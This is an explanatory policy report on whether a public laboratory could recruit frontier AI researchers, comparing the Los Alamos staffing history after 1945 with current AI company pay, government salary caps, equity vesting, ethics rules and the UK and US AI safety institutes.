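Some know-how left Los Alamos legally. William Penney, another member of the British Mission, went home and led the programme that tested Britain's first atomic bomb in October 1952. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut Britain off from further American secrets, but Penney and his colleagues still had their experience from Los Alamos.

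### The departures after August 1945

When Japan surrendered, most of the reasons for staying disappeared at once. Professors wanted to return to their universities, which were now competing to hire physicists, and companies were also making offers. Graduate students had to decide whether to resume their degrees. Most of the soldiers wanted to leave the military. Broken water pipes and shortages in the winter of 1945–46 made the decision to leave easier.

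The physicist Carson Mark recalled that the Los Alamos staff had shrunk to half or perhaps a third of its size by the end of 1945. The figure is approximate, since he was speaking nearly forty years later, in a discussion among veterans published in the laboratory's magazine, Los Alamos Science (1983). Those who left included some of the people who knew how to assemble a bomb. For a while, the only laboratory that could assemble atomic weapons was short of the staff to do it, even as the United States was telling the world about them.

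Norris Bradbury, a physicist on leave from Stanford, took over from Oppenheimer in October 1945. He agreed to stay for six months and remained until 1970. One of his first steps was to stop paying departing employees' fares home, which forced people to decide whether they were staying. About 700 people attended university-style lectures for junior staff, which had begun the month before he took over. In February 1946 the laboratory introduced a new pay scale that was more attractive to people who had earned higher salaries elsewhere.

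Bradbury brought many senior wartime scientists back as consultants, often for months at a time. He let staff do basic research and tried to move routine production elsewhere. New permanent houses also helped convince people that the laboratory had a future. The chemist George Cowan left for graduate school in 1946 and came back in 1949. Bradbury later said the laboratory grew from 1,200 employees in 1946 to 3,000 in 1954.

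The veterans give him much of the credit for this recovery, and he seems to have been persuasive. But the Soviet test in 1949 and the Korean War also gave the government a strong reason to spend more on weapons. A public laboratory in quieter times might not recover so quickly from losing half its staff.

Keeping the University of California as the contractor also took persuasion. Its president, Robert Sproul, said he would be very happy to be rid of bomb making, plutonium and New Mexico, and the university repeatedly tried to end the contract. Lawrence wanted government money for a new particle accelerator at Berkeley, and Seidel describes how he helped keep the university at Los Alamos and got the accelerator.

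### A second public laboratory

In 1952 the government opened another nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Teller thought Los Alamos wasn't pursuing the hydrogen bomb hard enough, and he and Lawrence had pressed for a rival. The University of California ran both laboratories, so their scientists formally had the same employer while competing to produce better designs.

The rivalry soon became public. In 1954 Bradbury responded angrily to a book that questioned his staff's loyalty and commitment to the hydrogen bomb. In a statement reprinted in Los Alamos Science, he insisted that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon then in existence, and noted that his staff had worked a six-day week for almost three years from March 1950 to speed up their work.

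The government created a competing domestic laboratory because it wanted faster progress on the hydrogen bomb against the Soviet Union, even though the bomb had no commercial market and there was no company to overtake. Moving AI researchers onto the public payroll could therefore end competition between companies but leave a race between public laboratories or between countries.

### What was different in 1943

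Total war gave Groves advantages that no AI laboratory has now. The government could draft young men, control wages and take over a school in New Mexico as a site. It had already put most of the country's physicists to work on the war, so Los Alamos was competing mainly with other government-funded projects. An AI researcher who leaves a public laboratory today doesn't risk being drafted, and may well double or triple her pay.

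There was also no private market for people who could design atomic bombs. Los Alamos did have to compete for machinists, whose skills were useful in any factory, and its fixed pay rules worked badly for them. Later in the war, it offered a bonus to machinists who came without their families, because it had too few houses. As with the machinists, private employers compete for frontier AI researchers, but the gap between what a company and a government can pay is much larger.

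Fear of a German atomic bomb gave many of the scientists, especially the refugees, a shared reason to work quickly. Nearly all of them stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, so fear wasn't the only thing that kept them there. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British Mission, was a rare exception who left in late 1944 after learning that Germany didn't have a serious bomb programme. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about an enemy. Some want to beat China, some think the race itself is the main danger, and many of the best researchers studied in China.

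The scientists at Los Alamos also knew roughly when they had to finish. They needed a working bomb by the time the factories had produced enough uranium or plutonium, and they could treat the job as a few years' interruption to their careers. Frontier AI has no agreed finishing point, and a laboratory that employed researchers to slow the race would have to keep them for as long as the race lasted. Its task would be closer to Bradbury's in 1946, when his staff could leave and other employers wanted them.

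## Could public pay attract frontier researchers?

In 1946 Los Alamos competed for staff with universities and ordinary industrial employers, and a better pay scale helped it recover. A public AI laboratory would have to hire from companies that pay largely in their own shares, which have recently been worth far more than any government salary.

### What the companies pay

OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million in 2025 was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The average leaves out salary and covers sales and office staff as well as researchers, so it probably understates what a frontier researcher gets.

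OpenAI's British subsidiary has to publish accounts. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees and spent £258 million on them. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) breaks the total down into £87.4 million in wages, £167.8 million in shares and a small amount for pensions and other benefits. Wages alone averaged nearly £800,000 per employee.

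The average pay package at OpenAI's UK subsidiary more than doubled in a year, from about $1.47 million to $3.1 million, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Infobae also reports that pay for the most senior researchers has risen by 50% since 2022 and in some cases exceeds $10 million a year.

Employees can't spend all of this. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* points out that the share figure is an accounting cost, and that while OpenAI remains unlisted, its staff can in practice sell shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors. A government salary is paid in cash, so $200,000 from a public laboratory is worth somewhat more than $200,000 in OpenAI stock. But the companies also pay higher cash salaries. LADbible's *OpenAI London employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026) notes that OpenAI advertised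 robotics jobs in September 2026 with base pay of up to $500,000.

The largest individual offers are harder to verify. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff bonuses of $100 million. 宁 (2026) reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that such offers existed. 宁 also reports that a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received $100 million for signing and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. The two sides may have disagreed mainly about how to describe the pay.

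Jamaica Gleaner's *Career* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, receives a $1 million salary plus bonuses and equity worth up to $150 million over five years. The highest reported package is the $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly gave researcher Andrew Tulloch, though Meta disputed the number when it first came out. Pay in China is lower but still far above government scales. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that elite specialists there can earn 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year.

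### What governments are allowed to pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees in the United States, is capped at $197,200 in 2026. The cap is tied to the pay of senior officials. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which covers staff around Dallas, the last three steps of the top grade all pay $197,200, so employees who advance through them get no raise.

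Federal agencies can pay up to $228,000 in a small class of senior scientific posts, according to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*. If an agency shows that a post is critical, OPM may approve a salary up to that of a cabinet secretary, which OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* sets at $253,100. Any higher salary needs the president's written approval. A separate law lets DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay up to one and a half times the cabinet rate, or about $380,000, but only in a handful of posts. Agencies can't use bonuses to get around these salary limits for most federal employees, whose total pay for the year is also capped.

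National laboratories can pay more than the civil service because their contractors set salaries outside the General Schedule, under a pay system that the Department of Energy approves. Federal law limits how much of any one employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government. That limit was about $650,000 in 2024, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. If the department agreed, a laboratory on the Livermore model could therefore legally pay a researcher around three times as much as a civil-service post does, but this would still be less than half of OpenAI's average stock award.

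The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has raised civil-service pay about as far as any government body has. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its 2026 recruitment page, *Expression of Interest*. The institute adds a technical allowance to the normal base salary. At the top level, the allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base only, worth about £21,600.

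Few applicants would get £145,000. In its spring *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, for a team that studies whether models behave differently when watched, the AI Security Institute expected to hire at £85,000 to £95,000, or at the next level up for exceptional candidates. The later page listed higher base salaries but cut allowances by the same amount, so total pay was unchanged.

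The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents, whose pay starts at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. The office advertised for a lead scientific adviser at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. EU officials pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, and many receive an allowance for living abroad, so these salaries are worth more than they appear.

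| Employer or pay scale | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all staff, 2025 | About $1.5 million on average | Stock only |
| OpenAI's UK subsidiary, 2025 | About £2.3 million on average | Wages, stock and benefits |
| US General Schedule, 2026 | Up to $197,200 | Salary |
| US senior scientific posts, 2026 | Up to $228,000 | Salary |
| US critical posts, 2026 | Normally up to $253,100 | Salary |
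| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 | Salary and technical allowance |
| EU AI Office, lead scientific adviser | About €160,000 to €180,000 | Basic salary |

London offers the most direct comparison because OpenAI and the institute both recruit there. OpenAI's average pay package in London is about sixteen times the institute's top salary, or between five and six times excluding shares.

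### What it would cost to close the gap

A government that hired 300 frontier researchers would, by some estimates, employ most of them. Paying each $1.5 million a year, to match OpenAI's average stock award, would cost $450 million a year. Paying each $200,000, close to the top of the General Schedule, would cost $60 million a year, which is $390 million less.

The extra pay would be large for a research payroll but small for a frontier AI project, so a government that could buy the chips could also afford the salaries. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimated that a CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. The extra pay over those three years would be $1.17 billion, or around 3% of that budget. Even if each researcher cost as much as the average employee at OpenAI's UK subsidiary, the extra pay would be about $870 million a year, or between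 6% and 8% of the budget.

The laboratory would become far more expensive if the government had to match the highest offers. Ten people on Wang's reported terms would cost about $310 million a year, more than five times the $60 million the whole laboratory would cost at federal rates. A single $1.5 billion package would pay all 300 researchers $200,000 each for 25 years. The laboratory could do without the few most expensive people, but companies pay these sums because they think those people matter most, so a plan to slow the race by hiring researchers presumably has to include some of them.

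Company stock and government cash are also different kinds of expense. OpenAI pays for its awards partly by diluting its existing shareholders, who accept this because they hope the company will grow. A public laboratory has no shares to give, so it would have to spend taxpayers' money to match what companies provide out of expected profits. It also couldn't offer the chance that an award would be worth ten times as much in five years.

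### The law and the voters would object before the treasury did

No ordinary US pay authority allows a salary near $1.5 million, so Congress would have to create a new one. Members would be voting to pay a few hundred people, many of them already rich, nearly four times the president's $400,000 salary. In Britain, the highest public salaries need a Treasury minister's approval.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, sets its own pay and funds itself by selling electricity. In 2020, when its chief executive was earning about $8 million a year, President Trump called the salary ridiculous, fired the chairman of the board and demanded a cut to $500,000. Pay at the authority stayed in the millions. So a public employer can survive a political row over one very large salary if it doesn't depend on Congress for its money. An AI laboratory would have 300 such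 salaries and would probably depend on Congress to fund them.

Hiring through a national laboratory's contractor would be the easiest way around the civil-service pay scale, but high salaries would face much the same political problems, since the Department of Energy would reimburse the contractor. US law generally forbids anyone outside the government from topping up a federal employee's salary, so a philanthropist who wanted to make up the difference in pay would have to fund a body outside the civil service.

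### Would researchers accept less?

Many scientists accept lower pay for work they like better. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), using job offers to biologists with doctorates. Comparing salaries across scientists can't show this trade, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered about a quarter less.

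A discount of that size would barely help a public AI laboratory. A researcher earning $1.5 million who took a 25% pay cut would still earn more than $1.1 million, but moving to a $200,000 job would mean a cut of 87%. The biologists Stern studied were also choosing among employers that paid broadly similar salaries, so his result doesn't show how people choose when one offer is seven times another.

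The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, found a gap of similar size in *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024). Federal workers with a doctorate or professional degree earned about 29% less in wages than comparable private-sector workers, and about 22% less with benefits included. The government still employs many highly educated people at this lower pay. Some of them probably value job security, which isn't counted in the comparison, as much as the mission. But these figures are averages across everyone with an advanced degree, including doctors, lawyers and economists, and few of these federal workers are giving up millions in private-sector pay.

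The evidence on AI researchers themselves mostly concerns moves between well-paid jobs. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries*, about the market in Israel, reports that researchers often choose an employer for the problems they would work on, the computing resources and the chance to learn from colleagues. Halk TV's *Rekor maaş yapay zekâ uzmanını elde tutmaya yetmedi* reports that Tulloch left Meta for Anthropic despite the $1.5 billion package. His move would be better evidence that public employers could attract researchers if he had taken a large pay cut, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed his terms, and Halk TV expects them to be comparable.

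High pay doesn't guarantee that researchers will stay. 宁 cites figures from People in AI, which tracks the job market, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same figures, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years, but this could reflect rapid hiring rather than departures. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and if that growth happened within a year, at least 60% of them were new, so the median would be under a year even if nobody had left. Meta's numbers are better evidence that people leave generous employers, though they don't show where those people went or what they earned there.

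Anthropic seems unsure how far its staff put mission before money. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate, quoted by Fortune (2026), answered that they "would not be happy". A public laboratory would ask for a milder sacrifice, since the salary would be secure, but recruits would have to make it as soon as they joined.

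The AI Security Institute's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its job advertisements promise freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. These hires are evidence that a government can recruit from frontier companies at civil-service rates. They are weaker evidence that it could recruit 300 people that way, because the first to join are likely to be the ones who care least about pay.

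Researchers willing to accept a low public salary may also be the ones who worry most about the race. If the salary mainly attracts them, companies would lose some of the people most likely to argue for caution and keep those who would rather press on. The public laboratory would gain committed staff, but the effect on the companies could be the opposite of what its supporters want. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this selection is.

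Researchers who are already wealthy could be easier to recruit. Someone who has made $10 million can afford to work for £145,000, and AI companies' staff have been able to turn their shares into cash. OpenAI's current and former staff reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, and Anthropic bought back about $4.7 billion in April 2026. A public laboratory might therefore have the most success recruiting people who joined a company early and have little left to earn there.

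### Shares that researchers would leave behind

Companies retain employees partly by delaying their equity. Employees gain ownership of a stock award as it vests over a set period of work, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the unvested shares. Most of Anthropic's recent stock awards vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, which draws on the company's October 2026 filing to list its shares.

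IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested. Holders would still have to earn the remaining $48 billion or so, which would be about $9 million each if divided equally among the company's 5,300 employees. The real distribution must be very uneven, since the options have an average purchase price of only $2.89 and so belong largely to people who joined early. The filing doesn't give individual holdings.

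Even so, if the government in the cost example had to compensate each of its 300 recruits for $9 million of lost options, it would spend $2.7 billion before paying any salaries, about seven times the yearly pay gap of $390 million. Most candidates could instead wait for their awards to vest before joining, but companies keep granting new ones.

Competition has slightly weakened this hold. OpenAI used to make employees wait six months before any of their stock vested, but Quartz reports that it dropped the rule to stay competitive. New hires therefore give up less stock if they leave early, whether for a rival or a public laboratory.

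Vested shares cause a different problem. US federal employees commit a crime if they work on a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A researcher with millions of dollars in Anthropic stock therefore generally couldn't do the jobs a public laboratory would want them for, such as testing Anthropic's models or advising on a rule that would mainly affect a few frontier companies.

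The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to sell the shares. Federal ethics officials can issue a certificate that lets a new employee postpone the capital-gains tax if the proceeds go into government bonds or diversified funds. But OpenAI's staff can sell their shares only when the company holds a sale. Anthropic's staff would face restrictions even after a listing. Eligible holders could transfer up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company published its annual results. Until they had sold, researchers who joined the government would have to step aside from some of the work or get a waiver, and a waiver for somebody with $20 million at stake would be hard to defend in public.

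A company could solve part of the problem by letting awards vest early for people who enter government, as some Wall Street banks have done for departing executives. Critics saw this as a way to buy goodwill from future officials. An AI company would also have little reason to help its best researchers leave.

People who work for the contractor that runs a national laboratory aren't federal employees, so the criminal law on financial interests generally doesn't apply to them, though they must follow the conflict-of-interest rules in the laboratory's contract. The contractor model therefore loosens the limits on shareholdings as well as on pay, but the public still has reason to worry about an evaluator who owns part of the company being evaluated.

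### Two pay scales in one building

Under the "no loss no gain" rule at Los Alamos, an industrial physicist could earn 25% more than a former professor. A modern laboratory using the same rule might pay a university computer scientist $200,000 and a recruit from OpenAI $1.5 million, more than seven times as much.

The AI Security Institute already has a modest version of this arrangement. With its technical allowance, a senior researcher can earn almost twice as much as a civil servant on the same base salary. The institute can defend the difference because the allowance covers a recognisable group of jobs that pay far more outside government. A laboratory that paid AI researchers seven times as much as the physicists and security engineers beside them would find the gap harder to defend, especially if the project needed those colleagues just as badly.

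The laboratory could pay everybody more, but the cost would grow quickly. If it had 300 AI researchers and 1,000 other technical staff, raising the other staff from $200,000 to $400,000 each to avoid resentment would add $200 million a year, about one and a half times the original gap. Secondment would avoid a second public pay scale, since each company would keep paying its own staff. However, the difference in pay would remain, and the best-paid researchers would be working for the companies that the laboratory was meant to restrain.

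### If the bidding stopped

The race itself accounts for much of what companies pay researchers. 宁 argues that companies bid according to how much they would lose if a competitor hired the same person, so the premium would shrink once the competition ended or something other than talent became the bottleneck. Quartz compares the bidding to a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies would save money by capping pay together, but none can safely do so alone. Competition law generally forbids employers from agreeing on such a cap.

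A government could change this with a ban like the one in Hogarth's island proposal. That would leave a single employer, which could hire researchers for much less than $1.5 million, although some would move abroad or switch to work the ban didn't cover. Without a ban, the laboratory's bids would push pay up further.

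## What have existing government AI bodies managed to hire?

Britain and the United States have both hired AI specialists at government salaries, without banning anything or trying to match company pay. Britain has built a fairly large team this way, but the American team is much smaller, and two of its directors left between April and July 2026.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving worked at both companies before he became AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung left OpenAI and became AISI's chief technology officer.

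Irving had worked mostly on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and Leung had worked on governance. Neither was mainly known for training bigger models. This fits the worry that public salaries attract the researchers most concerned about the race, though two people are a small sample.

British departments must fill civil-service jobs through fair and open competition, except for some kinds of appointment. The institute says its "unique structure within the government" lets it "operate like a startup", but that description doesn't specify which hiring rules it can skip. Its technical allowance is the clearest departure from normal practice.

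The headcount also excludes people who have left. If 20 people a year left for companies and the institute replaced them all, it would still have 100 technical staff, but it would also be supplying the industry with experienced people. Anyone who wants to use public employment to slow the race therefore needs to know how many people leave and where they go.

### Collin Burns's four days

The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It runs unclassified tests of American and foreign models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and is the industry's main government contact for such testing, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, but replaced him within days. Burns had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in December 2024.

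Officials said little about why. In the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman said the new director would be Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Neither mentioned Anthropic in the statements Mitchell reports.

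The better-known explanation comes from anonymous sources, who told Ian Duncan of the Washington Post that the White House had forced Burns out. A passage from the Post quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official* (2026) says that he started on a Monday and "was pushed out Thursday by the White House", where officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, also citing the Post, adds that he was asked to resign.

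Mitchell's sources, also unnamed, said Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Fall. Mitchell first reported that Burns would leave CAISI, then corrected her article. The two accounts may be compatible, since onboarding often continues after someone's first day.

The Post's explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model anyway.

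Burns was willing to take a government job, so money didn't prevent this hire. If the Post's sources are right, his past work at Anthropic did. That would be a serious problem for a public laboratory, because a government could fall out with any of the few companies it needs to recruit from. Recruits also face a risk that salary comparisons leave out. Under Anthropic's usual four-year vesting, somebody who left after 16 months, as Burns did, would give up about two-thirds of their first equity award, and could then lose the new job within a week.

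### A small centre with a small budget

The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall resigned in July after three months. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, became acting director.

In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent director, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

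CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in 2025, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The $10 million would pay for about three average employees at OpenAI's UK subsidiary.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at companies. He wanted the centre to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would take more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed a bill that would double the centre's budget to $20 million, but he thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

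Budget and steadier political support probably do more than salary caps to explain why the British institute is so much bigger. Its top salary is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the cap on the main US federal pay scale, yet it has around five times as many technical staff as CAISI had in total. That ratio is rough because the counts come from different dates.

The end of publication may also hurt recruitment if AI researchers value the chance to publish as the biologists in Stern's study did. CAISI can't match company salaries, so the other reasons for working there matter more.

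OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it doesn't expect to lose many of its best researchers there. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI may also want an official tester whose results customers and foreign governments will trust.

### How long it takes to hire outsiders

LawAI's report *Building AI Surge Capacity* looks at how quickly the US government could bring in outside experts during an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model. It draws on public records and interviews with people in government, companies, universities and non-profits.

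LawAI concludes that the great majority of the relevant expertise is outside government and that it is most concentrated in companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. CNAS (2025), a national-security think tank, also found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies. One of LawAI's interviewees thought the national laboratories had more expertise than people generally realise, but said the laboratories also had trouble recruiting.

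LawAI acknowledges that these findings are a best guess, because even the government has no complete list of its cleared AI specialists. The findings also concern US citizens who can respond to AI risks, not the people who train frontier models. Companies presumably employ an even larger share of that second group.

The law gives agencies several ways to hire somebody quickly, and LawAI considers three of them promising:

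| Route | Advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to company employees | They can't do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | The home employer can't share the cost |

The first route would suit secondments very well, but it excludes the frontier companies. Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, and a security clearance can take longer.

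A permanent laboratory could tolerate a six-month wait more easily than a government in a crisis could. But a researcher with an offer from a competing company may not want to wait.

The Department of Homeland Security recruited roughly 50 people for its AI Corps in a 2024 campaign, which shows that an agency can hire technologists quickly. LawAI reports that a number of them have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation, which let federal employees leave with several months' pay. A laboratory that had to keep researchers for as long as the race lasted would need to retain them through several changes of administration.

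LawAI thinks keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive. That is plainly true for a body with CAISI's budget, though not for a centralised project with tens of billions to spend.

### Two-year tours

The US Tech Force is a more modest way to get technical people into government. OPM, the federal personnel agency, announced it in December 2025, with plans to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at federal agencies. Partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, can let experienced managers take leave to join, and they agreed to consider hiring people who finish the programme.

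Few of these recruits are likely to be frontier researchers. The work is mainly improving the government's own software and data systems, and early-career staff haven't usually had time to learn how to manage a large training run. The programme makes it easier for people with that skill to leave a company, because they can return more easily afterwards.

### A reserve that may not exist yet

President Trump ordered an even lighter arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government who would help with national-security problems "as needed". They would presumably keep their usual jobs.

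The memorandum gave the director of OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. He could meet that deadline without enrolling anyone. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes the plan sound firmer, describing the reserve as one of "top non-governmental experts". The government doesn't appear to have announced a working reserve since.

Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested" and expects clearance times to be an obstacle. It also describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic under which cleared AI specialists help test and secure commercial models. This arrangement may be a better guide to how the reserve would work than any public laboratory, since it lets an agency use a company's experts without hiring them away.

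LawAI had proposed something similar in much more detail. Its reservists would pass their background checks in advance, train together regularly and serve for short periods as special government employees, a legal category for temporary staff. They would have job protections like those of military reservists. Much of this would have to be in place before a crisis, because an agency that waited until then would face the same three-to-six-month delay.

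NSPM-11 is meant to accelerate the government's use of AI and secure a lasting American advantage, and nobody designed the reserve to slow the race. Scott Kupor, the OPM director responsible for setting up the reserve, argued in October against broadly slowing AI development, because adversaries would carry on. He said in an interview that there is "no magical kill switch", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

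### Do short tours hold know-how or circulate it?

Suppose a public laboratory used two-year tours to keep 50 frontier researchers out of the companies at any one time. It would have to recruit 25 people a year and, once full, would send 25 back each year. Over a decade, about 250 people would pass through, which by some estimates is most of the frontier workforce. The companies would have 50 fewer researchers, but they would also be hiring people who had spent two years working alongside their competitors' former staff.

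Whether people returning from a government tour speed the companies up depends on what they did during it. Someone who had spent two years training frontier models with colleagues from three other companies would bring back a good deal of tacit knowledge, while someone who had tested finished models would mostly have learned how to test them.

At the rate RAND gave, algorithms become eight times as efficient in two years, so a tester returning to a company might need time to catch up, which would slow diffusion a little. But she would also know a lot about how models fail, and the company could use that knowledge to fix its products and release them sooner.

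The existing bodies mostly do this second kind of work. The British institute recently compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on hacking tasks, and found the open models were four to seven months behind. Its staff need to understand frontier models well to measure this, but they don't have to build any. They may therefore pose little risk of spreading companies' training methods, though the institute also does research on safeguards and alignment that it hopes developers will use.

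A reserve takes hardly anybody away from the companies. A hundred reservists who each served one month a year would remove about eight person-years of work annually across the industry. LawAI wants to draw on people at companies partly because AI changes so fast that the most current expertise is usually at the frontier. Reservists who stopped doing frontier work would become less useful to the reserve.

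These bodies are decent evidence that some senior people will accept government pay and that a government can still lose them for political reasons. They are much weaker evidence about whether hiring such people slows the race. The British institute's recruits from frontier companies are a fraction of its 100 or so technical staff. Even if all of them had been valuable to a company, the effect of their absence on such a fast-growing industry would be very hard to detect.

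## Would government computers and scientific data draw researchers?

Public AI bodies in Britain and the United States have recruited mostly by appealing to people's sense of mission. A national laboratory can also offer some of the world's largest scientific computers and data that no company owns.

Compute matters to a researcher because it limits how many ideas she can try. Developers usually test a change on small models before trying it on a large one. Suppose each test uses 64 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for a week. With 250 GPUs, she could run almost four tests at once, or about 200 a year. With four GPUs, each test would take 16 weeks, and she would finish about three a year.

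*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that academic AI researchers surveyed in 2024 could typically use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Campus clusters often have a few hundred good GPUs, but people across the university share them and may wait a long time for a turn, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024).

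### Do researchers choose employers for their chips?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says computing power draws AI researchers. In an interview with The Information, reported by Windows Central, he said candidates for other parts of Meta had asked how much they would be in charge of, while AI researchers wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many GPUs as possible. He also implied that Meta could offer more compute per researcher than its rivals.

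Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to talk about chips, since Meta's pay offers were attracting a lot of criticism. Meta also lost about as many research scientists in a year as it hired, despite its compute. Noam Brown's account of joining OpenAI is better evidence, because he says he turned down more money to take a job that came with people and compute.

The largest survey on the question suggests that most AI researchers care more about colleagues than about compute. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 500 researchers in the United States. Of these, 90% said talent or specialised knowledge was very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire more people, and only a fifth would first buy compute. CSET,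 the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, also reports that most academics didn't regard compute as a major reason to leave for a company.

But the survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and probably included few frontier researchers. Respondents who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and were more likely to call compute an important reason to leave academia. Frontier researchers are presumably closer to these heavy users than to the average respondent.

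Job records show that AI researchers have moved into industry, but not whether they went for the compute or the pay. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, and young academics increasingly left for large, established firms. Those firms have a lot of compute, but they also pay far more. By 2021 the top 1% of researchers in industry earned $1.94 million, compared with $392,000 in universities (both in 2015 dollars).

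Researchers who left for industry also published 65% fewer papers a year. A public laboratory with a powerful enough computer could offer both compute and the freedom to publish, which few employers do now. This might appeal most to academics who would otherwise join a company. Hiring them would slow the race indirectly, by leaving companies fewer people to replace staff who leave.

### How the machines compare

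Counting chips is misleading because newer ones do several times as much work as older ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, therefore measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024.

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates these capacities from satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true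 capacity.

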